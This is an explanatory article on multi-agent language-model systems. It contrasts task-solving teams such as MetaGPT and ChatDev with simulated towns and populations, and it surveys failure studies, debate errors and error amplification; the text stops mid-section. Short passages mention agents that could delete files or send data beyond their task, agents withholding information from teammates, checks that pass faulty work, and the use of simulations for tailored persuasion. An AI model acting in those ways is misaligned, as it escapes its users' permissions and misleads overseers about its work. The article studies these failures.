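# Task-solving and world-simulation systems built from language-model agents

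## Two uses for a group of language-model agents

A multi-agent system based on language models is a computer program that runs several agents at once. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, with its own instructions. The agents send one another messages and act in a shared setting. People build these systems mainly to get work done or to observe how a group of agents behaves. In a task-solving system, the agents split up work such as writing a program or researching a report, and somebody uses the result. In a world-simulation system, the agents play townspeople, shoppers or governments, and a researcher studies what the group does. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these uses problem solving and world simulation in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*.

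### What makes a language model an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file or look anything up, and it retains nothing between replies unless other software puts the earlier text back into its input. A programmer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. On each pass, the surrounding software describes the current situation to the model, the model replies with an action, and the software carries out that action and includes the result in the next pass. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition fits a team of agents working on a task better than it fits a simulated townsperson, who has no assignment to finish and keeps acting until the simulation ends, but both use the same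 loop.

The instructions come at the start of the model's input and, in a team, describe a role. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) sets up a small software company of agents and gives each one a name, a job, a goal and some constraints. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar company. Its notation represents a role as just one model plus one opening message, so the programmer and reviewer can be the same model reading different opening text.

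In a simulated population, an agent's instructions are a persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. For *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wrote a one-paragraph persona for each inhabitant of a simulated town. One inhabitant, John Lin, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who lives with his wife Mei, a college teacher, and their son Eddy, a music theory student. He likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind.

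Memory takes more work to set up, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). For a short job, the conversation is enough because, as Willison points out, it still contains the earlier steps of the loop. Longer jobs need a store outside the model and a rule for choosing what to put back into the context window. Qian and colleagues pass on only the finished solution of each phase, so the agents that test a program never see the discussion of its design. Park and colleagues keep a written record of what each townsperson has seen and done, and their software selects the entries relevant to the current situation.

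A tool is an operation that the software performs when the model outputs a request for it. In the company that Hong and colleagues describe, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. The townspeople have an equivalent. When the model writes that Isabella is making espresso for a customer, the game software sets the coffee machine in her café to "brewing".

The environment is whatever the agents act on and get feedback from. For a programmer agent, it is mostly a code interpreter, which runs the code and returns its output or an error message. For an agent playing a townsperson, it is a map of houses, shops and a park, along with the people and objects in view. In *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) also include the rules on how agents may communicate and an interface through which an outsider can read the system's state or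 interrupt it.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses it only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance a "workflow". By that standard, the software company is at least partly a workflow, because its members work in a set order. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies the term "agentic AI" to co-ordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue objectives together, which easily covers the company but barely covers the town. Under a broader definition that covers both, an agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads its situation, decides what to do, acts through tools or messages, and sees the result.

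### What changes when agents exchange messages

Working in a group changes very little for an individual agent. A message from another agent is part of its input, alongside error messages and search results. But another model wrote the message, and the receiving agent often has no independent way to check whether it is true.

The designer also has to decide which agents read what. Hong and colleagues use a common pool where every agent posts its documents and subscribes to the kinds its role needs, so the architect reads the product manager's requirements and can ignore the tester's documents. Qian and colleagues put agents in pairs, one instructing and one responding, and let them talk until they agree. In the town, agents start conversations with whoever is nearby. Under all three arrangements, each agent has only part of the information, and a statement can pass through many agents after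 the one that first produced it.

Hong and colleagues warn that messages can get garbled as agents pass them along, as in the children's game of telephone. They have agents exchange documents in a fixed format instead of chatting, which is plainly sensible for a task-solving system. A researcher using agents to study rumours might want to keep the garbling, since rumours also change as people pass them on, but would need to know whether they change in the same way among agents as among people.

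### A team writes a small program

Hong and colleagues give a worked example of their company in operation. It starts with a user's one-line request for a Python program with a window for drawing an image.

The product manager agent reads the line and writes a requirements document, which contains the product's goals, a few "user stories" (single sentences on what a user would like to do and why) and notes on competing products. The document goes into the common pool. The architect agent, which waits for this kind of document, then chooses the Python libraries, lists the files the program will need and sketches how they call one another. A project manager agent turns the list into tasks, one for each file.

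The engineer agent then writes the program's files. One file defines a colour picker, a button that opens a palette and stores the colour the user selects, with black as the starting value. The engineer can run its code, and if the interpreter returns an error, the agent compares the message with the requirements and the design, revises the code and runs it again, up to three times. Finally, the tester, which Hong and colleagues call the QA engineer, writes unit tests, short programs that each check one expected behaviour. One test checks that the picker starts on black. Another sets the colour to white and checks that the picker reports white. The user ends up with a program called "Drawing App" and the documents the agents wrote while building it.

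The printed documents do not quite match, though. The user asks for a drawing program, while the requirements describe a colour meter, which shows the red, green and blue values of whatever is under the mouse pointer. The documents may come from two different runs. But if a team really had drifted from one product to the other, the two tests would not reveal it, because a colour picker that starts on black and can turn white would pass in either program. A passed test shows that the code does what the tester expected, so somebody still has to check the original request to see whether the tester expected what the user wanted.

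### A town hears about an election

Park and colleagues simulate a town of twenty-five agents, one of whom, Sam Moore, is running for mayor. When Sam meets Tom Moreno at the grocery store, the software adds to each agent's observations that the other is in view. It then gives the model Sam's description, the time, the place and Sam's memories of Tom, and asks what Sam would say. The answer becomes an observation for Tom, and a second prompt, with Tom's description and memories, produces his reply. The agents take turns until one of them ends the conversation. In this exchange, Sam mentions his candidacy, Tom asks why he is running, and Sam talks about his years in local politics and his new ideas.

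Later that day Tom discusses Sam's chances with John Lin, the pharmacy shopkeeper, who has already heard the news from somebody else. John thinks it is great that Sam is running. Bit by bit the candidacy becomes the talk of the town, with some inhabitants in favour and others undecided. Nobody wrote a script for the spread of the news. (Verbs such as "tells" and "thinks" are shorthand, as Park and colleagues say of their own account; they do not mean to credit the agents with human-like agency.)

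No error message can show whether the town reacted as a real town would. John's warmth towards Sam has one obvious source, the sentence in his persona about how kind and nice Sam is, so some of the public mood may only repeat what was written into the personas. Tom is harder to interpret. He tells Isabella, who runs the café, that he dislikes Sam and finds him out of touch. Yet when a user poses as a reporter, John answers that he, Tom and a third friend have all agreed to vote for Sam. The two excerpts appear in different places and may come from different runs. If they came from one run, a programmer would suspect a bug. A student of elections could not be so sure, because people tell different neighbours different things, and friends misreport each other's votes. Only a comparison with actual voters could show whether Tom is inconsistent in the way that people are or in the way that language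 models are.

### Similar machinery, different standards

The company and the town can run on the same model. Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Hong and colleagues, who relied mainly on its successor GPT-4, ran some trials on GPT-3.5 too. The two kinds of system can also share most of their code. OpenBMB's *AgentVerse* (2023), an open-source toolkit, includes both a "task-solving" and a "simulation" framework. A user types one command to start a brainstorming team and a slightly different one to start a classroom with a professor and eight students. Separate modules provide the two kinds of environment, and a settings file specifies which task to load.

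The same run can count as task-solving or as simulation, depending on its purpose. Hong and colleagues describe their team of agents as a simulated software company and liken it to simulated towns. A management scholar could run the company unchanged and ask whether real product managers and engineers hand over work in the same way. The drawing program would then be a by-product, and a misunderstanding between the agents, which the program's user would count as a defect, might be the most lifelike part of the run.

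The two uses therefore differ in the standard people apply to the result. Qian and colleagues look at whether a program is complete, with no stubs, whether it runs, and how closely it matches the request. For simulations, Chen and colleagues name consistency with the real world as an important measure, while Park and colleagues asked human judges how believable their agents' answers were. Believability does not guarantee consistency with the real world, since a viewer can find a simulated election campaign believable even though no real town would have run it that way.

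### Two pairs of safety questions

The obvious worry with a team of agents is whether its output is correct. This is easier to check in software, where automated tests can catch many faults, but Anthropic still considers human review crucial for judging whether a solution fits the larger system. A written report isn't run through an interpreter, so a false sentence can go unnoticed for much longer than a syntax error in code.

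Another issue is control over what the agents do while producing the output. An agent that can run code could also delete files or send data somewhere if its environment allows it, even while producing a flawless program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that a safe underlying model is not enough, because the prompts, tools and environment need safe design too. Control also includes being able to stop a team. Hong and colleagues write that a person can start, watch and halt their system, but they list interrupting an individual agent as an open challenge.

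A simulated population can do harm without any agent misbehaving. Suppose a city council tests a new tax on ten thousand simulated residents, sees little protest and adopts it. If the real residents are then furious, the harm comes from the council's trust in the simulation. A simulation's validity is how far its results support a particular claim about the people it represents. Validity can differ between claims, so a simulated town might be a fair guide to how fast news travels but a poor guide to how people vote.

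Software that produces believable people can also be misused to create a crowd of fake supporters, or to test a hundred versions of a misleading message before sending the best one to real voters. Park and colleagues name deepfakes and tailored persuasion among the risks of their agents and recommend keeping logs as a partial safeguard. Improving the agents' validity would not remove these risks and may increase them, since a manipulator could test messages more accurately on a population that responds as real people do. Poor validity offers little protection either, because a fake commenter can convince readers without representing the electorate.

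Associating correctness and control with agent teams, and validity and misuse with simulated populations, is mostly an inference. Research on the two is largely separate, and each field has concentrated on its own problems. The questions still overlap, since a criminal can use a well-run team of agents, and a simulated citizen with a live internet connection needs the same supervision as a programmer agent.

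## How surveys draw the line between the two kinds

The labels "problem solving" and "world simulation" come from survey papers. Guo and colleagues use them as the only two entries in the first column of their main table, headed "Motivation". The eleven rows on problem solving cover software teams, groups of robots, a team that helps chemists prepare complex materials, and agents that debate the answer to a question. The twenty rows on world simulation cover societies, games, psychology experiments, economies, recommender systems (software that suggests films or products), policy making and epidemics.

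The remaining columns describe how each system works. The environment can be a software "sandbox", such as a code interpreter or the rules of a game, or it can be "physical", as for robots. Some systems have no environment, and their agents only talk to one another. The designer may write the agents' profiles, have a model generate them, or derive them from existing data. Agents may cooperate, debate or compete. In a layered structure, they talk mainly to agents at their own level or the next one. In a centralised structure, messages go through one agent or a small group, and in a decentralised structure any agent can talk directly to another. The last columns show where the agents get feedback and how they adjust to it, for example by storing memories or changing their own goals.

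Because motivation and design have separate columns, a reader can count how often they go together.

### Do the two kinds have different designs?

The two kinds differ most clearly in whether their agents compete. Eight of the eleven problem-solving rows list cooperation, the other three list only debate, and none lists competition. Six of the simulation rows list competition. These are three games, a market for information, a town with rival restaurants, and a simulation of wars between countries. Competition within a software team would mostly waste effort, but a simulated market needs it to be realistic.

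Layered communication is less useful as a marker, since only the three software rows list it. Guo and colleagues explain that software teams usually have it because they copy the stages of real software development. Decentralised communication, in which agents talk directly to one another, does not distinguish the two kinds. It appears in seven of the eleven problem-solving rows, four of which also list a centralised structure, and in every simulation row that lists any structure. Seven simulation rows, including the one for Park and colleagues' town, list none.

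Guo and colleagues write that simulations often give their agents no feedback, because the researchers want to analyse what happens rather than improve the agents. Yet no row in the table has "none" in the feedback column. Even a simulation of emotions spreading through a social network has "agent interaction" there, perhaps because the column counts any message from another agent as feedback.

Two smaller patterns fit the division better. Feedback from humans appears in three rows, all of them problem solving. These are the software companies of Qian and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues, and the chemistry team, where human experts have a central role because experiments are expensive and language models make things up. Profiles derived from data also appear in three rows, all of them simulations. In one, a thousand agents get their tastes from MovieLens-1M, a dataset about film viewers.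 Both patterns make sense, because somebody wants the output of a task-solving system and can send it back, and a simulation usually has real people to imitate. But three rows each is weak evidence, and all but one of the systems in the table date from 2023.

### Two kinds or three

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *A survey on LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2024), keep the same two areas of application. Some of what they put under world simulation is hard to recognise as simulation. MarioGPT, a version of GPT-2 that produces Super Mario levels from written requests, seems to be included only because it involves games. The section on recommender systems covers models that imitate shoppers and film viewers, but also models that make the recommendations, which would ordinarily count as task-solving.

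Recent papers still use the two headings. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent platform, uses them for two of its three groups of applications. *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) introduces multi-agent systems with the same pair, then combines them by dividing work among specialised agents to make a simulation more realistic.

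Chen and colleagues, who collected 125 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, add a third purpose, which is to evaluate the agents themselves. Fixed test questions can leak into a model's training data, so a model may score well only because it was trained on the answers. A game or auction among agents unfolds differently each time and is harder to memorise. Researchers can also use the same setting to train agents by rewarding them for doing well. For this purpose, researchers study the language model itself, and the agents do not need to produce anything useful or resemble real people.

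*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding et al., 2024) calls all these systems simulations and divides them into three types. An individual simulation imitates a single person, a fictional character or a demographic group, with no interaction between agents. In a scenario simulation, a small group of agents works together toward a goal, such as writing software, answering a question or reviewing a paper. A society simulation is used to study what emerges when agents interact, and "does not aim to solve a task or problem".

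Under this scheme, the two software companies are scenario simulations. The old boundary remains between scenario and society simulations. Mou and colleagues report that researchers evaluate scenario simulations by how well the agents solve the task, and society simulations mainly by comparing them with real-world data. The boundary doesn't depend on the number of agents, since well over a dozen of the society simulations in their table have ten agents or fewer.

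### Cases that the surveys place differently

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill villagers at night, and by day the whole group argues over whom to vote out. Guo and colleagues put the game under world simulation, as do Wooldridge and colleagues, which fits if the aim is to see how agents bluff and persuade. But the game also has winners, so playing it can also count as solving a task. Mou and colleagues class it as a scenario, and Chen and colleagues mention it under all three of their purposes. Chen and colleagues list the share of games won among the measures for task-solving, name Werewolf among simulated social games, and, in their chapter on evaluation, cite a study that trained Werewolf players.

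TradingGPT, a financial trading system, is similarly hard to classify. Its agents have layered memories and individual trading characters, and they debate before deciding. Guo and colleagues place it under world simulation, in the economics group, although they list its goal as "Improving financial trading". They also list its environment as physical, a term they define by physical objects and real-world physics. Mou and colleagues place it among the task-driven scenarios. That seems right, since a trader using it would care whether it made money, not whether it behaved like a human trader.

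Guo and colleagues' table also lists a study of an information market as a simulation, while Mou and colleagues' table lists it as a task-driven scenario. Buyers in such a market cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they have little reason to pay for it. The study let agents look at information temporarily before buying, and the quality of their decisions and answers improved. Either label is defensible because better answers are a task result, and whether real buyers and sellers would behave like the agents is a question about the world.

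Chen and colleagues describe Park and colleagues' town as a simulation but list one of its measures under task-solving. For that measure, Park and colleagues converted the human judges' rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games. Chen and colleagues discuss another measure, how news spread through the town, under simulation. A score that rises when agents do better can look like a task score even when nobody has given the agents a task.

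The same confusion is easier to see in *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), a review of how to operate agent systems. One of its tables has a column of success rates that are not all comparable. SWE-agent, which repairs software, has 33.83%, and WarAgent, in which agents play countries in historical wars, has 45.89% on an entry for the Second World War. A repair succeeds when the software works afterwards. A simulated war presumably succeeds when its countries act as the real ones did, because a simulation in which every country kept the peace would be a poor reconstruction of 1939.

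### Design, purpose or standard of success

These cases suggest that the line probably doesn't separate systems by design. Mou and colleagues place two systems in different categories even though the agents in both all act as reviewers of scientific papers. They class MARG, which writes reviews, as a scenario, and AgentReview as a society simulation, among studies that observe how individuals and organisations behave. Much the same group of agents could serve either use, as with the software company when a management scholar uses it.

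In practice, surveys classify systems more by subject matter than by purpose. Guo et al. and Li et al. tend to put work on games and finance under simulation, whatever the researchers wanted from it, probably because social scientists study games and markets. This is a convenient way to arrange a survey, but it doesn't help a reader decide what evidence a particular result needs.

Purpose, the heading that Guo and colleagues chose, is a better way to divide the systems. If they had applied it strictly, they would have grouped the trading system with the software teams. But a system can have several purposes at once. Researchers could use the record of one Werewolf game to build a stronger player, test a theory of persuasion or compare two language models.

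The standard of success fits the cases best, as long as it is applied to individual claims and not to whole systems. For example, a tally of games is enough to show that certain agents usually win at Werewolf, but showing that they lie the way people do requires records of people playing. Both claims can come from the same games, but evidence for one does not support the other.

The standard for judging a system should follow from its purpose, but researchers can choose a measure that doesn't suit their purpose, for instance by reporting win rates in support of a claim about human deception. A reader therefore has to compare what the researchers needed to measure with what they did measure. Some simulations also can't be compared with data. Mou and colleagues note that researchers simulating imaginary settings have often relied on people or language models to judge how human the agents seem.

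### An older version of the split

The distinction is older than language models. In the mid-1980s, according to Wooldridge and colleagues, researchers in "distributed AI" began to ask how networks of communicating programs could solve problems together by sharing tasks or information. Social simulation started earlier. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, place the first social-science doctoral thesis to use computer simulation about five years after the first programmable computer began operating, in the period after the Second World War. Later researchers built agent-based models, in which a social pattern arises from many individual agents, traditionally driven by simple written rules. Marks (2012), in *Analysis and synthesis*, says that social scientists use such systems for explanation and computer scientists use them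 for design. The two fields were close enough that people confused them, as *Agent-based computing from multi-agent systems to agent-based Models* (2017) points out.

Forecasting has never fitted neatly into either kind. Holme and Tsvetkova describe an early simulation of American presidential elections that served much as election predictors do now. A forecast is an output that somebody wants, like a computer program, but it is only good if the simulated voters resemble the real ones. Some language-model systems likewise simulate people to complete a task.

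### Safety in the four surveys

None of the four surveys gives task-solving and simulation separate sets of safety questions. Guo and colleagues discuss hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, and warn that one agent's false statement can spread when other agents accept it and pass it on. They do not list misuse among their challenges. They suggest that simulated wars might help prevent real ones, but in that passage they do not ask how closely the simulated countries behave like real governments.

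Chen and colleagues say little about safety directly, but two of the technical problems they describe bear on it. First, errors accumulate because each round of a system's work builds on the one before. Second, agents often fail to portray the people they are supposed to imitate, because of how developers train language models. Chen and colleagues connect this second problem, which is one of validity, specifically with simulation. Elsewhere they treat simulation as safer than large social experiments on real people, which are expensive and can end in violence.

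Only Li and colleagues have a paragraph headed "Misuse". Their examples are large-scale disinformation and cyber-attacks, and they don't separate what a team of agents might do from what a simulated population might do. Mou and colleagues have no section on safety. They mention ethics mainly as a reason to experiment on simulated people instead of real ones. They cite a paper by Chaudhary and Penn subtitled "New regimes of autonomous manipulation and control", but in connection with simulated opinion surveys.

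The surveys therefore only partly support the contrast between the two kinds of system. Chen and colleagues and Mou and colleagues link simulation to comparison with reality. The evidence linking task-solving to control is weaker and consists of little more than the three rows with human feedback in Guo and colleagues' table. No survey links misuse specifically to simulated populations.

The contrast in the table below is a hypothesis. It would be much weaker if agent teams mostly failed at jobs where nobody can check the answer, because their errors would be as hard to detect as errors in a simulated town. It would also need revision if simulated populations did most of their harm when they were accurate.

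| | Task-solving system | World-simulation system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | The output does what the user wanted, and the agents stay within their permissions | The results match the real people or institutions closely enough for the claim in question |
| Typical error | One agent's mistake, which the others accept and build on | A plausible result that real people would not have produced |
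| Who bears the harm | The user, and anyone whose files, data or money the agents can reach | People subject to a decision that relied on the simulation, or people whom someone uses it to deceive |

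## How an agent team produces a result and where errors enter

An agent team produces a result by passing partly finished work from one agent to the next, and an error can enter or slip through at every handover. In the simulated software companies of 2023, the programmers fixed the order of the handovers in advance. In newer systems, a lead agent divides the job as it goes along, so the designers don't know beforehand how many agents will work on it.

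### A job in a fixed order

Qian and colleagues illustrate ChatDev, their company of agents, with a request to program Gomoku, a game in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The job goes through design, coding and testing, with an instructor agent and an assistant agent at each stage.

The design agents turn the user's request into a written description of what the program should do. The coding agents write the program from that description and fill in the parts they left unfinished. In the testing phase, a reviewer reads the code and tells the programmer what to fix, such as an infinite loop. The agents then run the program and repair any faults they find. Because the agents in each phase pass on only their solution, those in the next phase don't learn of any doubts raised earlier.

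Qian and colleagues blame many coding errors on vague instructions, so they have the assistant ask the instructor for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a library the program needs. This helps if the instructor has the right answer. But the instructor may be the same model working from much the same text, in which case it may guess.

Agents can also follow their instructions correctly and still deliver the wrong result. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reran the original code of MetaGPT, the other system modeled on a software company, and found that finished files were placed where the architect agent's early design had specified, not where the task required. Each agent had worked from the previous agent's document instead of looking at the task's own files.

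Handovers between agents add to the number of tokens a team uses. Tokens are the words and word fragments by which providers bill for the use of a model. Hong and colleagues, who built MetaGPT, compared it with ChatDev on seven programming tasks. MetaGPT used about 31,000 tokens per program and ChatDev about 19,000, although MetaGPT's programs were also three times as long. In a smaller trial on two tasks, an engineer agent working alone cost $0.92, and a person had to correct its code ten times. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the cost to $1.39 and reduced the corrections to 2.5. The larger team cost about half as much again, but it is better value if the person's time is counted as a cost.

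### A job split up by a lead agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team that answers research questions. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches, assesses the results, searches again and returns a condensed answer. The lead agent combines the answers and decides whether to start more subagents. Finally, a citation agent receives the report and the collected findings and matches statements to their sources.

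In one of Anthropic's tests, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A team of agents found them by dividing the search among subagents, while a single agent that searched step by step failed.

Dividing the work introduces its own errors. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent couldn't correct them midway because it waited for each batch of subagents to finish, and the subagents couldn't talk to one another. Early versions also started fifty subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and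 more than ten for complex research.

A subtler risk is that a subagent could omit its doubts about a source from its condensed answer, leaving the lead agent with no sign of them.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents (neither is a current model any more) outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic's teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do.

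*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving teams and single agents the same budget. On average, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 80.8% better to 70% worse. Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations. They did worst at a planning game set in Minecraft. To build a wall there, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

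### The parts of an agent system

Kim and colleagues write an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω). *A* is the set of agents, and *E* is the environment they share. *C* is the communication topology, a list of which agents can send messages to which. Ω is the orchestration policy, which sets how to combine the agents' answers, whether a lead agent can overrule the others, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

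Each agent in turn consists of a language model, a set of possible tool uses, a memory and a decision function π. The function takes the history *h* of what the agent has done and seen, and selects the next action α. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the software appends both to the history:

α = π(*h*), *o* = *E*(α), new *h* = *h* followed by (α, *o*)

This is the same agent loop, except that when the history outgrows the context window, the software cuts part of it and the agent continues without that part.

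In Anthropic's research system, *E* is the web and the user's documents. During the search, *C* contains only the links between the lead agent and its subagents, so the team is centralised. Besides centralised and decentralised teams, Kim and colleagues study hybrid teams, which have a lead agent and some direct links between subagents, and independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages and whose answers the software joins together without comparing them.

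*C* determines where a false statement can spread, and Ω determines whether anything stops it. Two teams with identical links can therefore behave quite differently if one lead agent compares the answers and the other only pastes them together.

### Running it, reviewing it, asking a person

The most dependable check on code is to run it. In the first version of MetaGPT, agents only reviewed one another's code and overlooked errors because the reviewers hallucinated too. Hong and colleagues then let the engineer agent run its program and see the result. On two standard sets of short programming tasks, the share solved at the first attempt rose by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. On larger programs, the average number of human corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83.

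A program that runs may still be unfinished. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran but only 56% were free of placeholders, the stubs that stand in for missing code. At least 32% must therefore have run with parts missing. A complete program can also be wrong. A Gomoku game, for example, could run without errors but award the win for four stones in a row instead of five. To catch that, someone has to write a test that places four in a row and checks that nobody wins. Qian and colleagues consider such tests often impractical for programs with complex interfaces or a lot of user interaction. Tests in which another model plays the user depend on how well that model imitates one.

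Programs can run far more often than they do what the task asked. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a failure if it did not achieve what the task asked for. By that standard, ChatDev succeeded on a third of their programming tasks and MetaGPT on 40%. Qian and colleagues used different tasks, so the drop from 88% doesn't measure the gap exactly.

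For written reports, developers often use a second model as reviewer. Anthropic has a model grade each report on whether its claims match the sources, whether it covers everything the user asked about, and how good the sources are, among other points. The grading works best when the question has a clear answer. It missed at least one fault, which human testers noticed. Early versions of the system preferred websites written to rank high in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Checking claims against sources can miss this fault because a claim can match a bad source.

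A person can notice that sort of thing and can also say whether the result is what they wanted. But the records that Cemri and colleagues studied average more than 15,000 lines each, so a user will normally look only at the end product. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal that would prompt the user to look further. In the same study, three judge models that were given a team's final answer and the correct one sometimes disagreed about why the run had failed.

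*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgement in autonomous systems, argues that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole, because components that each work as designed can still fail in combination. MetaGPT's misplaced files are a small example. A reviewer who compared each document with the one before it would have found nothing wrong. (Even a correct final result leaves open whether the agents reached it by acceptable means.)

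### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Cemri and colleagues built their list of failures by having expert annotators read the records of more than 150 runs of five systems, note what went wrong, and group the notes into types. When three annotators applied the draft list to the same five runs, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions until agreement reached 0.88. The team then had OpenAI's o1 model apply the list, and its labels agreed with the experts' at 0.77. They also tested whether the list fitted runs from two other systems that had not been used to make it.

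The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the collection to more than 1,600 runs of seven systems. A model labeled the full set, since there were too many runs for people to have read at that level of detail. The list has fourteen types of failure in three groups. The shares below come from an earlier analysis of just over 200 runs.

| Group | Share of failures | Types of failure |
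|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the agent's own role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
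| Verification | 21% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The exact shares deserve little weight because the same version of the paper also gives 37%, 31% and 31% for the three groups, probably from a different round of labelling. Frequent failures are also not necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. Two other models showed the same pattern with higher figures.

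Bad checking looks like the main cause of failure in that comparison partly because of how the comparison is set up. If a team delivers a wrong answer after a check, the check was wrong almost by definition. A designer can learn from this where the team last could have caught the mistake, but the mistake itself may have occurred much earlier.

The earlier mistake that caused a failure is difficult to find. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a run in which one bad decision at the sixth step misdirected everything after it. In one of the paper's experiments, automated tools identified the responsible agent in 52% to 69% of cases, but the exact step in only 23% to 38%.

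Cemri and colleagues conclude from their list that better models won't be enough, because an organisation of capable people can also fail if its structure is bad. In their trials, changes to roles and structure improved ChatDev by 15.6%, which they regard as too little. Their argument is plausible for failures such as withholding information, which a more capable agent could do just as easily. But the systems in their main comparison ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and Kim and colleagues later found that stronger models did better under every arrangement they tried. Models have improved considerably since 2024, and some of the fourteen failure types, such as losing track of the conversation, may prove to be weaknesses of the models of that time.

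The list also assumes that all the agents work for the same person. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and hold private information. Three of the fourteen failure types cannot occur in this setting, because the agents have no shared conversation to lose, restart or repeat. Others change meaning. For example, withholding information is a fault in a software team, but an agent bargaining for a buyer should withhold the most the buyer would pay.

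### Errors that survive a discussion

Some teams try to catch errors by debate. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) classifies what goes wrong in such debates. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks from fields such as medicine, finance and ethics. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond the first round.

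Language models then sorted the errors in these debates into six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate could fall into more than one category. In a sample of 200 debates, human annotators first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed labels.

Failures of recovery, in which the agents had a chance to correct a mistake but did not, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. A figure near 100% is unsurprising, since all these debates ended wrongly. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained an error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful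 ones.

Problems often start in the second round, when the agents first see one another's answers. They then make fewer reasoning errors but agree prematurely more often. When most agents started with the wrong answer, the group reached the correct one only about a third of the time. When only a minority had the correct answer, those agents abandoned it more than twice as often as they persuaded the others.

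*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting debate in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the last stage turned the evidence from earlier stages into a confident probability, though no one had checked whether that evidence had any substance. Both debates and sequential chains can thus produce unwarranted confidence, debates through too much communication between agents and chains through too little.

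Pitre and colleagues note that their debates do not cover software teams or long jobs in which agents work through shared files. Their agents also ran on open-weight models, some of them small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest systems.

### What "17.2 times" counts

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams to measure how errors grow when agents work together. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which cover web browsing, financial analysis, the Minecraft planning game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of setup, model and benchmark instead of 270. The researchers kept prompts, tools and budgets the same so that differences between teams would come from how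 the agents were connected.

In their best-known result, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times, and centrally coordinated teams 4.4 times.

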